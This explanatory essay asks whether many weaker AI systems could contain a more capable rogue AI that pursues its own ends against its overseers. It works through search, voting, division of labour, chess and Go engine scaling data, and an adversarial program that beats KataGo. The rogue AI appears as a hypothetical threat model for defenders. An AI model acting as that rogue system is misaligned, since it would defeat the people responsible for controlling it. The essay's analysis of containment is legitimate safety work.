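# Whether many weaker AI systems can offset one more capable AI system

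## The question and the arithmetic behind it

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own ends against the will of those responsible for it. Suppose one appeared that was better at most tasks than any other model. Legitimate actors (the companies, governments and others who run AI systems under human direction) would still have older models and safer, more restricted ones to defend against it, and could run them in very large numbers. The question is whether those numbers can make up for the difference in quality.

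Whether many weaker AI systems can offset a more capable one matters for AI risk because quantity may be the only advantage defenders have over a rogue system. They may have much more computing power but no model as good. If quantity is enough, they have some hope of containing a rogue system after it appears. Otherwise, nearly everything depends on preventing one.

"Weaker" and "stronger" only mean something relative to a task and a budget. The weaker of two systems is the one that succeeds less often at the task when both have equal resources, and the capability gap is the difference between their success rates. A model can be weaker than another at finding software bugs but stronger at chess. The exchange rate is the number of copies, attempts or units of computing that the weaker system needs to match one stronger system on a given task. It might be 5 or 5,000, or no number might be enough.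 For language models, the resource is usually inference compute, the computing used to run a trained model. People often measure it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic statement of the issue, distinguishing three ways in which a mind could far exceed the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and it grows when someone adds more of them or organises them better. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* adds that, by Bostrom's definition, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in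 practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

In these terms, the legitimate actors have a collective and the rogue AI has quality. Bostrom thought each form is especially good at different tasks (its "direct reach"), but each could eventually produce the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. A big enough collective could, for instance, design a better mind, but that doesn't help defenders who need an answer within days.

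How many smaller intellects are worth one better one depends on how their separate efforts combine, so Bostrom's categories do not determine the number. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) uses Ivan Steiner's 1972 classification, which sorts group tasks by how members' efforts combine. Depending on the task, the group's result is the best member's result, the worst member's, the average or the sum. Greater numbers can help in four main ways: by search, by voting, by division of labour and in direct contest.

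### Search

Some tasks need only one success, such as one valid proof or one flaw in a program. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then k attempts all fail with probability (1−p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k

If a weaker system succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 1%, it will succeed at least once in 300 attempts about 95% of the time. To match a stronger system that succeeds with probability P on its single attempt, the weaker one needs log(1−P) / log(1−p) attempts. With p at 1%, that comes to 69 attempts for a P of 50%, 230 for 90% and 459 for 99%, which is affordable where computing is cheap.

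The weak point in this arithmetic is p, because a success rate of 1% is nearly always an average over many problems, and very different situations can produce the same average. Suppose the weaker system always solves one problem in 100 and the other 99 are blind spots, which it can't solve however often it tries. It then averages 1% on a single attempt at each problem, and 300 attempts at each still solve only 1% of them. In an intermediate case, the system has a 10% chance on one problem in ten and no chance on the rest. It also averages 1% on a single attempt, but 300 attempts at each problem solve about 10% of them.

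Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. It is calculated by computing 1−(1−q)^k for each problem, using that problem's own success rate q, and then averaging the results. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that as k grows, coverage rises towards a ceiling of one minus the share of blind spots, which are problems with q = 0. If the stronger system's success rate is above that ceiling, no number of attempts by the weaker system is enough to match it.

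Experiments can't measure the ceiling directly, though. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 74% chance of remaining unsolved after 300 attempts, and until it is solved, it looks the same as a blind spot. Sunkaraneni and colleagues give the same caution about their own data, in which doubling the attempts from eight to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

Coverage also assumes that somebody recognises the correct answer. Picking it out of the attempts is called selection, and whatever checks the attempts is called a verifier, which can be anything from a program's tests to another model's assessment. Best-of-n sampling is the common procedure of drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one judged best.

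Generating good answers and recognising them are separate abilities, as a construction by Sunkaraneni and colleagues shows. Suppose, for example, that a task has 1,000 possible answers, all acceptable except one, and a system picks among them at random. Its answers are acceptable 99.9% of the time, but even a million samples don't help identify the bad one, because the system picks in the same way whichever answer is bad. Information about quality has to come from somewhere else, such as running the answer if it is code.

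A judge can be useful even if it prefers the better of two answers only slightly more often than chance. Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote can make the result reliable, provided that the repeated judgments are independent.

### Voting

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct, and needs two premises: every voter is right with the same probability p above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's accuracy then rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. For an odd number n of voters it is

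the sum, over every j greater than n/2, of C(n,j) · p^j · (1−p)^(n−j)

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j voters out of n. The table shows what this comes to for voters slightly better and slightly worse than a coin.

| Independent voters | Majority right, if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
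| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

About 41 voters who are each right 60% of the time match one who is right 90% of the time. The number needed rises steeply as the voters get closer to guessing, to about 163 at 55% accuracy and about 4,100 at 51%.

The theorem reverses when p is below one half, so adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Two extra voters can change the outcome only when the majority leads by a single vote. In that case, they correct a wrong majority with probability p²(1−p) and overturn a right one with probability p(1−p)². The first probability is larger only when p exceeds one half. A majority vote among people who are each right 40% of the time is therefore less accurate than any one of them. With more than two options, the threshold is lower. If the most popular answer wins, each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option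 than any single wrong one, so adding voters who are right 40% of the time helps if their errors are spread evenly over three wrong options.

Independence is the premise that fails in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never talk to each other may still not be independent, because shared evidence, concepts and methods push them towards the same answers. When the shared evidence is misleading, most of the voters go wrong together, and adding more voters only confirms the error. The entry favours a more realistic version of the theorem, in which a very large crowd is right about as often as its evidence points the right way.

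Mistakes that several systems make on the same questions are correlated errors. Statisticians have a simple correction for them, which Fortuna and Bertalanič apply to language models. If the correlation between any two voters is ρ, then N voters are worth only

N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

independent ones, and that number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of just 0.1, the 41 voters shrink to about 8, and even an infinite number would count as 10. Ten or so independent voters who are right 60% of the time reach about 75%. So the expert who was worth 41 of them is now out of reach, roughly speaking, for any number. (Roughly, because the correction strictly concerns how fast random variation shrinks, and voting accuracy only follows it approximately.) A proof in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) leads to the same place: under correlated errors the majority's error rate settles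 at a fixed level, and perfectly correlated models gain nothing from being many.

The correlation ρ is especially high among copies of the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small open-weight models and found correlations between 0.64 and 0.93, which made 30 copies of a model equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, which probably raised the correlations.

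An ensemble combines the answers of several different systems into one. This should improve accuracy, but less than one might hope, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance, and more accurate pairs agreed in their errors more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the same models would be nearly perfect for search, where one correct answer is enough if it can be recognized.

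Counting every vote equally is also wasteful when some voters are better than others. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the solution to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). If the voters are independent, the two options are equally likely beforehand and everyone's accuracy is known, the best possible rule gives each vote the weight

log( p / (1−p) )

which is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. For the 90% expert the odds are 9 to 1 and the weight is 2.20. For a 60% voter the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the weight is 0.41. One expert's vote therefore weighs about 5.4 of the weaker votes.

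The expert's weight of about 5.4 votes and the earlier figure of 41 voters measure different things. The weight applies to votes already cast. Each weaker vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5 and each vote against divides them by 1.5, so a lead of about 5.4 votes multiplies the odds by 9, as the expert's vote does. Among 41 weaker voters, on average about 25 are right and 16 wrong, a lead of roughly 8, but the lead is often only 1 or 3, which is weak evidence. Averaged over all leads, the crowd is right 90% of the time. Someone who has both the crowd and the expert should side with the crowd when it splits 24 to 17 against the expert, and with the expert when the split is 23 to 18.

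Weaker voters can improve a group's accuracy even when it includes a stronger one. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) uses a committee of five, with a weight of one third for each of two members and one ninth for each of the other three. If the first two, the experts, are each right 90% of the time and the others 60%, following one expert gives 90% accuracy, a simple majority gives 87.7%, and the weighted vote gives 92.7%. The weighted vote does better because the three weaker members decide the outcome only when the experts disagree.

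Weighting can also make use of a voter who is usually wrong, because the logarithmic weight is negative when a voter's accuracy is below one half. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that, in two-way choices, one can take the opposite of such a voter's answer. These methods require knowing how accurate each voter is. When the accuracies are poorly known, the cautious rule that Berend and Kontorovich analyse cannot exploit a single outstanding expert as the optimal rule does.

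Averaging numerical estimates works like taking a majority vote. The expected squared error of the average of N independent estimates is b² + σ²/N, where b is the bias they all share and σ² is the variance of a single estimate. Adding estimates shrinks the second term but not the first. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models make order-of-magnitude guesses, bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging over copies of one model could remove very little of it.

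### Division of labour

Many workers can also split one job. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N equal workers, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ( s + (1−s)/N )

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that cannot be divided among workers limits how much faster extra workers can finish it. If 10 hours of a 100-hour job cannot be divided, ten workers finish in 19 hours, a hundred finish in just under 11, and no number can finish in less than 10. Matching a single worker who is five times as fast takes 9 ordinary workers, and matching one who is nine times as fast takes 81. No number of ordinary workers can match one who is ten times as fast.

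Even this is optimistic because it ignores output lost to poor coordination. Output per person falls as groups grow, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect and attribute to poor coordination and reduced effort. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person working at ten times normal speed, who finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person would. It suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could probably do anything a collective could, at least as well. The one exception it discusses is a group's variety of knowledge and approaches, but even that advantage is doubtful because a single fast system could try different approaches in turn.

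The history of science is a possible large-scale test of the question, but people interpret it differently. A commenter under the same summary claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, leaving total output almost unchanged. Others replied that the early scientists had taken the easy problems. The commenter had not put the data online, and a fall in advances per scientist would fit both interpretations anyway.

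Quality matters most when every part of a job has to succeed. If a task has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. If a good verifier lets the weaker system check each step and make a second, independent try at any that failed, its success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and it completes the whole task 95% of the time. This method applies search within each step, and the whole task still fails if there is any step the system gets wrong on every try.

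### Direct contest

In games, and perhaps in conflicts, the two sides do not work on the same problem separately. They act against each other. Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. For the weaker of two players, D points behind, the expected score is

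1 / ( 1 + 10^(D/400) )

A 200-point gap gives the weaker side 24%, a 400-point gap gives it 1/11, or about 9%, and an 800-point gap gives it about 1%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds in the stronger side's favor by ten.

The rating formula has no term for the number of players on a side, so a hundred players rated 1600 have no collective rating until someone specifies how they choose a move together. For a computer program, quantity usually means more computing per move, and the amount needed to close a rating gap depends on how many points each doubling adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a doubling always added 50 points. Closing a gap of 400 points would take 8 doublings, or 256 times the computing, and a gap of 800 would take 16, or about 65,000 times. When the gain per doubling is constant, the computing required grows exponentially with the gap, and if the gain shrinks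 along the way, it grows even faster.

Quantity can also mean more games, and whether these help the weaker player depends on how the match is scored. Ignoring draws, a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins one game in eleven. If the player needs only one win, 32 games give a 95% chance of getting it. In a best-of-three match, the same player wins about 2% of the time, and a longer match lowers the chance further, just as adding voters makes a majority vote less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time.

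An attacker often needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attack. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each of 300 independent attacks, the probability that at least one gets through is about 95%.

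## Old chess engines given more computing power

Chess engines are the closest measured parallel to running older models in bulk. An engine is a program that searches possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best one. Old engines still run on new computers, so anyone can give a ten-year-old engine thirty times as much computing time as a current one and see which wins.

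More time lets an engine examine more positions, but the number it must examine grows exponentially with search depth. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of measurements by the developers of the leading open-source engine, describes this growth with a branching factor B, where a search to depth d visits B^d positions. Doubling the computing power therefore adds a roughly fixed amount, log 2 / log B, to the depth. When Stockfish 17 searches 30 half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn), B is about 1.7, so another doubling adds about 1.3 half-moves. This is why chess programmers express the value of computing power in Elo points per doubling. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) reports the same pattern in five fields, from chess and Go to weather prediction, with steady improvement requiring exponentially more computing power.

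### Two ways to measure the gap

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much of the progress in chess came from better software and how much from bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), he offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds out how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the old engine gets increasing computing power until it plays as well as the new one.

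In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware in the second. The gap between the same two programs would then be a factor of 100 or 10,000, depending on the match.

The ratios can differ this much because programmers write for the computers they have. A search method that helps only after examining millions of positions is no use on a slow machine, so the programmer of an old engine had no reason to include it. According to figures from the Stockfish developers, Stockfish 9 (2018) examined about 8 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 (2024) to search 10 half-moves deep from the starting position, and 33 times as many to search 30 half-moves deep. These figures come from single searches, and equal depth doesn't mean equal strength, but they suggest that the newer engine's advantage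 grows with the computing power available to both.

Defenders who had only older AI models would be in a situation like Christiano's second match, running an older system on current hardware against one designed for that hardware. Their ratio is likely to be the larger of the two.

### hippke's experiments

In 2020, the LessWrong user hippke had already run something close to the first match, and he described it more fully in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). He started with Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine rated 3302 when it examines 17.5 million positions per move. He played it against a copy with half the time, then played that copy against one with a quarter of the original time, and so on through twelve halvings. He ran 100 games for each of the first steps and up to 1,000 for the later ones. The table groups the halvings in fours.

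| Share of the original computing | Positions per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1/16 | 1.1 million | 3205 | 97 |
| 1/256 | 68,000 | 2802 | 403 |
| 1/4,096 | 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, when his rating was about 2860. Stockfish 8 drops to that rating when given between 1/128 and 1/256 of its original computing power. By hippke's revised estimate, an ordinary 1997 PC could have supplied that much, but actual PC engines reached Kasparov's level only around 2006. hippke's 2020 estimate had put the necessary PC as early as 1994, so the matching of computing speeds to years is rough.

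The second match was harder to arrange. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6.0, a leading engine of the 1990s, against a then-current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This shows that the gap is very large but not how large, since even a player rated 1,100 Elo points lower would be expected to score fewer than two points in 1,000 games.

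So he chose two engines closer together, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021, and varied their thinking times until they played equally well. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, with a range of 30 to 35. A good home processor of 2021 ran Stockfish only about 8 times as fast as one of 2013, so eight years of better hardware would not have been enough for the old engine to catch up. hippke estimates that the better hardware would have raised its rating by 189 points.

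The share of the gap that these 189 points represent depends on the ratings used. The two engines are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play versions against each other (making the share 30%), and 379 points apart on CCRL, an independent list that rates many different engines (making it 50%).

The choice of figure matters even more when one converts points into computing power. A common rule of thumb says that each doubling adds about 70 points. By that rule, the independent list's 379 points take 5.4 doublings, or about 43 times the computing power, while the self-play figure of 631 points takes 9 doublings, or roughly 500 times. The measured increase was 32 times, or 5 doublings, so the independent list comes close and the self-play estimate is too high by a factor of about 16.

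Self-play probably inflates the gap because versions of one engine share most of their code and evaluate positions similarly. A small improvement then decides games that it wouldn't decide against an unrelated opponent. The Stockfish project warns that Elo ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare. The Stockfish 8 ladder also consists of self-play, so it may overstate how much strength the engine loses at each step.

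The remaining difference between 43 and 32 is small, and the speed of the games may account for it. All of hippke's test games lasted 30 seconds or less, and a doubling adds more points in fast games. A gain of 379 points over 5 doublings averages 76 per doubling, but his numbers are not entirely consistent. If the first 3 doublings gain 189 points, or 63 each, the last 2 would have to gain 95 each, whereas the gain falls in every other measurement. A set of 100 games between equal engines also measures the difference only to within about 50 points either way, so unless he pooled many sets, his range of 30 to 35 is probably too narrow. A range of 20 to 50 would be safer.

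### Smaller gains and more draws

The number of points gained per doubling of computing power varies. hippke called the rule of 70 "forum wisdom" when asked about it. In his ladder, the first halving lowers Stockfish 8's rating by only 14 points and the last lowers it by 335, so near the top an old engine needs more computing power to catch up than the rule suggests.

A commenter asked whether this flattening comes from chess itself or from the way people tune engines. Developers test each change in thousands of very fast games, so an engine might play best at that speed. The flattening does seem to depend partly on the engine. Houdini 3, a rival from 2013, still gained 70 points per doubling at up to 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 fell below that at about 1 million. If tuning is the cause, programmers could rework an old engine to make better use of large amounts of computing.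 But if the flattening comes from chess itself, both sides are running out of mistakes to avoid, and the gap between them matters less and less.

More recently, the Stockfish developers tested Stockfish 14 (2021) against Stockfish 17, giving the older engine extra time. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as much time to match it. At 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, it needed about 16 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 17 was still ahead at 8 times, the largest multiple the developers list. Even so, the multiple clearly rose when both engines had more computing power, as expected from Christiano's point about adaptation.

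Draws make the same difference in strength look smaller. The developers play each opening twice, with the colours swapped, and count the result of the pair. In the 60-second games at equal time, Stockfish 17 won 85% of the pairs from deliberately unbalanced openings and was 164 points ahead. From ordinary openings it won only 38%, most of the rest were tied, and the rating gap shrank to 72 points. It lost fewer than 1% of the pairs in both cases. Because the engines were the same, the results show that a rating gap between strong players depends partly on how often the starting position allows a win.

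This helps the weaker side if it only needs a draw. From ordinary openings, Stockfish 14 with 8 times the time was only 7 points behind. It won 2% of the pairs, lost 6% and tied the other 92%. Matching the stronger engine exactly would have taken perhaps twice as much time again, to make up the difference in those few pairs.

Chess engines are still improving, but ratings now show little of the improvement. The Stockfish project reports that version 17.1, released in 2025, gained at most 20 rating points over its predecessor while winning nearly twice as many game pairs as it lost.

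### AlphaZero with a tenth of the time

Stockfish has improved gradually from version to version. AlphaZero was a more abrupt change. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and it used a neural network instead of handwritten rules to judge positions. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

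That is a lead of only about 52 Elo points, because 839 of the games were draws. By the rule of 70 points per doubling, Stockfish could have closed the gap with 1.7 times the computing power. But AlphaZero still won the match when Silver and colleagues cut its time to a tenth and left Stockfish's unchanged, so the rule fails at this level.

In shogi, where draws are rare, the experiment found how much extra time the weaker program needed to equal the stronger one. With equal time, AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer world champion. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, AlphaZero won 46%, so Elmo needed a little less than 100 times as long to match it.

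These ratios compare thinking time, but the two engines also ran on different hardware. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four chips built for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used. With a tenth of the time, AlphaZero examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more arithmetic on each, so it may have done at least as much arithmetic in total. In this match, Stockfish could not make up for judging positions less well by examining far more of them.

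### More copies instead of more time

In the comparisons so far, the weaker engine has had more time for a single search. Many copies of an older model would instead work in parallel, and how much performance they lose by doing so depends on how closely they can cooperate.

Processors that share one memory lose fairly little efficiency when they work in parallel. The Stockfish developers found that in 60-second games, eight threads gained 179 points over one thread, while one thread with eight times the time gained 218. If each doubling of time adds the same number of points, the eight threads matched one thread with about 5.5 times the time. A poster in the forum discussion *Stockfish 8 - Double time control vs. 2 threads* calculated the equivalent figure for two threads as 1.91. In short searches, 64 threads waste about half their work. Longer searches waste less, and the developers extrapolate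 that at tournament speeds even 300 threads might be 80% efficient.

Dividing a search is harder for separate computers that can exchange only short messages. *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010* (Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2013) describes a shogi program in which one computer assigns parts of the search to others. Eight machines working together won just over 70% of their games against a single machine, a gain of about 150 rating points.

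Copies can also work independently, with someone choosing among their moves at the end. In *The "Dreihirn"* (1985), the mathematician Ingo Althöfer described a player with three brains, made up of two chess computers that each propose a move and a human who picks one. If the computers agree, the human has to play their move. His first trio won 7 games and lost 13 against club players, and he kept trying with better programs for more than a decade.

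Whittington (1996), in *AEGON news 2*, collected the results. The trio, in which Althöfer chose between the moves proposed by two programs, usually performed 200 to 300 rating points above the two programs' average, although most of the tests had no more than 20 games. By the rule of 70 points per doubling of computing power, one program would have needed 7 to 20 times the computing power for the same gain. It would probably have needed less, because doublings are worth more at lower levels. Althöfer's own rating was 1900 to 1950, so by the 1990s he was improving on the results of programs rated well above him.

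The first trio performed at 1720, better than its computers, which were rated about 1500, but well below Althöfer's level when he played alone. Even a good chooser is limited to the moves the computers propose. Longer lists of proposals ease this restriction. Althöfer (1998) reports that he and two commercial programs, each listing several moves, beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, a variant that rearranges the pieces at the start.

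Engines can also be combined without a human, by majority vote. Hoki and colleagues had four shogi programs vote on each move and played the group against Gekisashi, one of the four, for 1,000 games. The strongest member, Bonanza, won 62% of its games against Gekisashi alone. The group won 73%, even though two of its members won fewer than 40% alone. The group was therefore about 90 Elo points better than its best member, using four times the computing power. By the rule of thumb from chess, a single engine given four times as long would gain 140 points, so voting was probably the less efficient use of the machines.

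Ito, Obata and colleagues (2011) found in *Consultation Algorithm in Shogi* that voting also helps among copies of one program if random numbers make them play slightly differently. In *Development of a Shogi AI Using Distributed Computing on Smartphones*, Hidaka, Ota and colleagues (2026) had 30 iPhones vote, using different versions of a model and added noise to keep them from agreeing too often. The group predicted moves more accurately than the best single model, which is weaker evidence of playing strength than winning games would be.

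Spoerer, Ikeda and colleagues (2014), in *Further Investigations of 3-Member Simple Majority Voting for Chess*, tested 27 groups of three chess engines and found that a group beats its strongest member when all three are almost equal in strength. If one engine is much better than the others, they outvote it on moves where it was right. For defenders, this means that voting can make a set of similar models perform somewhat better than the best of them, but adding much weaker models may do harm. None of these experiments showed a group of engines making up a gap of several hundred rating points by voting.

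Even Akara 2010, the system that Hoki and colleagues built from the four programs, depended less on its number of computers than it seemed to. It beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the best female professionals, in October 2010 with more than 200 computers connected. Its builders had not been able to test the large majority of these computers, so they gave those machines' votes very little weight in choosing moves.

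## Go and Hex programs: search, training and an upset by a weaker player

Programs like AlphaZero can use extra computing power in two ways. Their developers can train the neural network for longer, or the program can search more positions during a game. Defenders with an older model may only have the second option, so it matters how much extra search makes up for less training.

The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these to build a tree of continuations, one position at a time. It follows moves that have led to good positions, or that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network there and updates the average estimate for each move along the path. Each pass through the tree is called a visit. After using its allotted visits, the program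 usually plays the move it has visited most often.

### Training and search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. An existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave him a fixed standard for comparison. He trained about 200 networks, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and had these versions play one another.

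Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size. That is 150 points per doubling, and Jones summarises it by saying that a player with twice the compute wins about two games in three. (A lead of 150 points actually predicts 70%.)

On the 9×9 board, a network with a tenth of the training needs about 15 times as much search to play equally well, and one with a hundredth needs about 225 times as much. Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 visits, so his data cover training gaps of up to about 200-fold. Each network's strength also follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows, so further visits eventually help less.

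Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But the developer trains the program only once, while the player has to run a search for every move.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that Elo ratings also rise with the logarithm of training compute in two games other than Hex, Connect Four and Pentago.

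### The random-number model

Jones noticed that his result resembles a very simple game, which he credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with a draws beats a player with b draws with probability

a / (a + b)

A player with twice the compute wins two times in three. The same odds would arise if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. If Hex worked this way, ten players with one draw each could match one player with ten draws, as long as they could recognise their highest number.

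The model fits less well as the difference in compute grows. It sets the stronger player's odds of winning equal to the ratio of compute, so a tenfold advantage is worth 400 Elo points. Jones measured 500, which means the odds grow as that ratio raised to the power 1.25. With a hundredfold advantage, the model predicts odds of 100 to 1, but the measured slope gives about 316 to 1, so the weaker player wins about a third as often as predicted.

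The comparison with the random-number game also fails at both ends of the scale, because in that game a doubling always helps. Below a certain amount of training, a network plays no better than chance, so doubling a very small amount achieves nothing. A network that already plays perfectly can't improve either.

The model's main limitation for defenders is that Jones gave the extra compute to a single network. He did not test a team of ten poorly trained networks against one with ten times the training, so his results don't show that the two sides would be equal. Copies of one network would probably do especially poorly, since their errors are correlated. Jones says that, on his evidence, the model's agreement with the Hex results can only be considered a lucky coincidence.

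### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed, shows how much strength search can add. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move to which it gave the highest probability. With 5 seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185. That 2,130-point gap implies that the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

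Judging by the search speeds in the paper, 5 seconds allowed roughly 10,000 to 20,000 visits. On that estimate, the gain averages 150 to 160 points per doubling, about twice the rule of thumb for chess. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, reports about 200 points per doubling even for its final network. So a defender can become much stronger by searching more at run time, at least in Go.

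But the stronger side can also search. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used 48 of Google's neural-network chips, and AlphaGo Zero used 4. AlphaGo Zero won their match 100–0.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested networks from KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program of its time. An early network with 1,600 visits per move won 3,173 of 3,200 games against a much later one that could not search. But when both networks search, each gains about the same number of rating points each time its visits double, so the later one stays ahead. To match it, the early network needs a roughly constant multiple of the later one's visits, whereas with Stockfish the multiple grew as both engines got more time. Each visit also takes the early network only about a fifth as much computing, because it is smaller.

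### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues mainly aimed to beat KataGo without building a better Go player. They trained a program, which they call the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Because a new program loses nearly every game against KataGo and learns little from them, they started the adversary against early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

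The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. When KataGo played without search, it passed while behind on points under the rules in force, and the adversary won 99.9% of the games. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A few lines of code that prevented early passing stopped the attack completely, as did a modest amount of search.

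Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person who has played for a few months could see the danger and save the ring.

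This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Training the adversary took 14% of KataGo's training compute and about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had played. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half as much training, won 94% of its games against the repaired KataGo.

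More search only partly helped KataGo. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also gave it a billion visits on each of five positions where it had made its decisive mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

People could copy the method too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against the top KataGo program on a public Go server, without computer help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

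The adversary plays ordinary Go badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public on the same server and earned about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It still predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which may have hurt its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much.

### Strength is not one number

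By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would rate it about 620 points above KataGo and far above every human, yet beginners beat it. No set of ratings can fit these results because they are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that, in such cases, players' long-run ratings depend on who plays whom. The adversary would have a very high rating if it mostly played KataGo and a very low one if it mostly played club members. Similarly, a capability gap measured on a general test may not predict what happens between two particular systems.

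Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were thought to be rare among strong players. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes the usual picture of a game as a spinning top, with many circles at medium skill and few at the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in games from two online chess servers. The KataGo result doesn't contradict the chess data, because people on chess servers play many opponents and mostly try to play well in general, whereas the adversary trained only to beat KataGo. Circles may look rare partly because few players train to beat one particular opponent.

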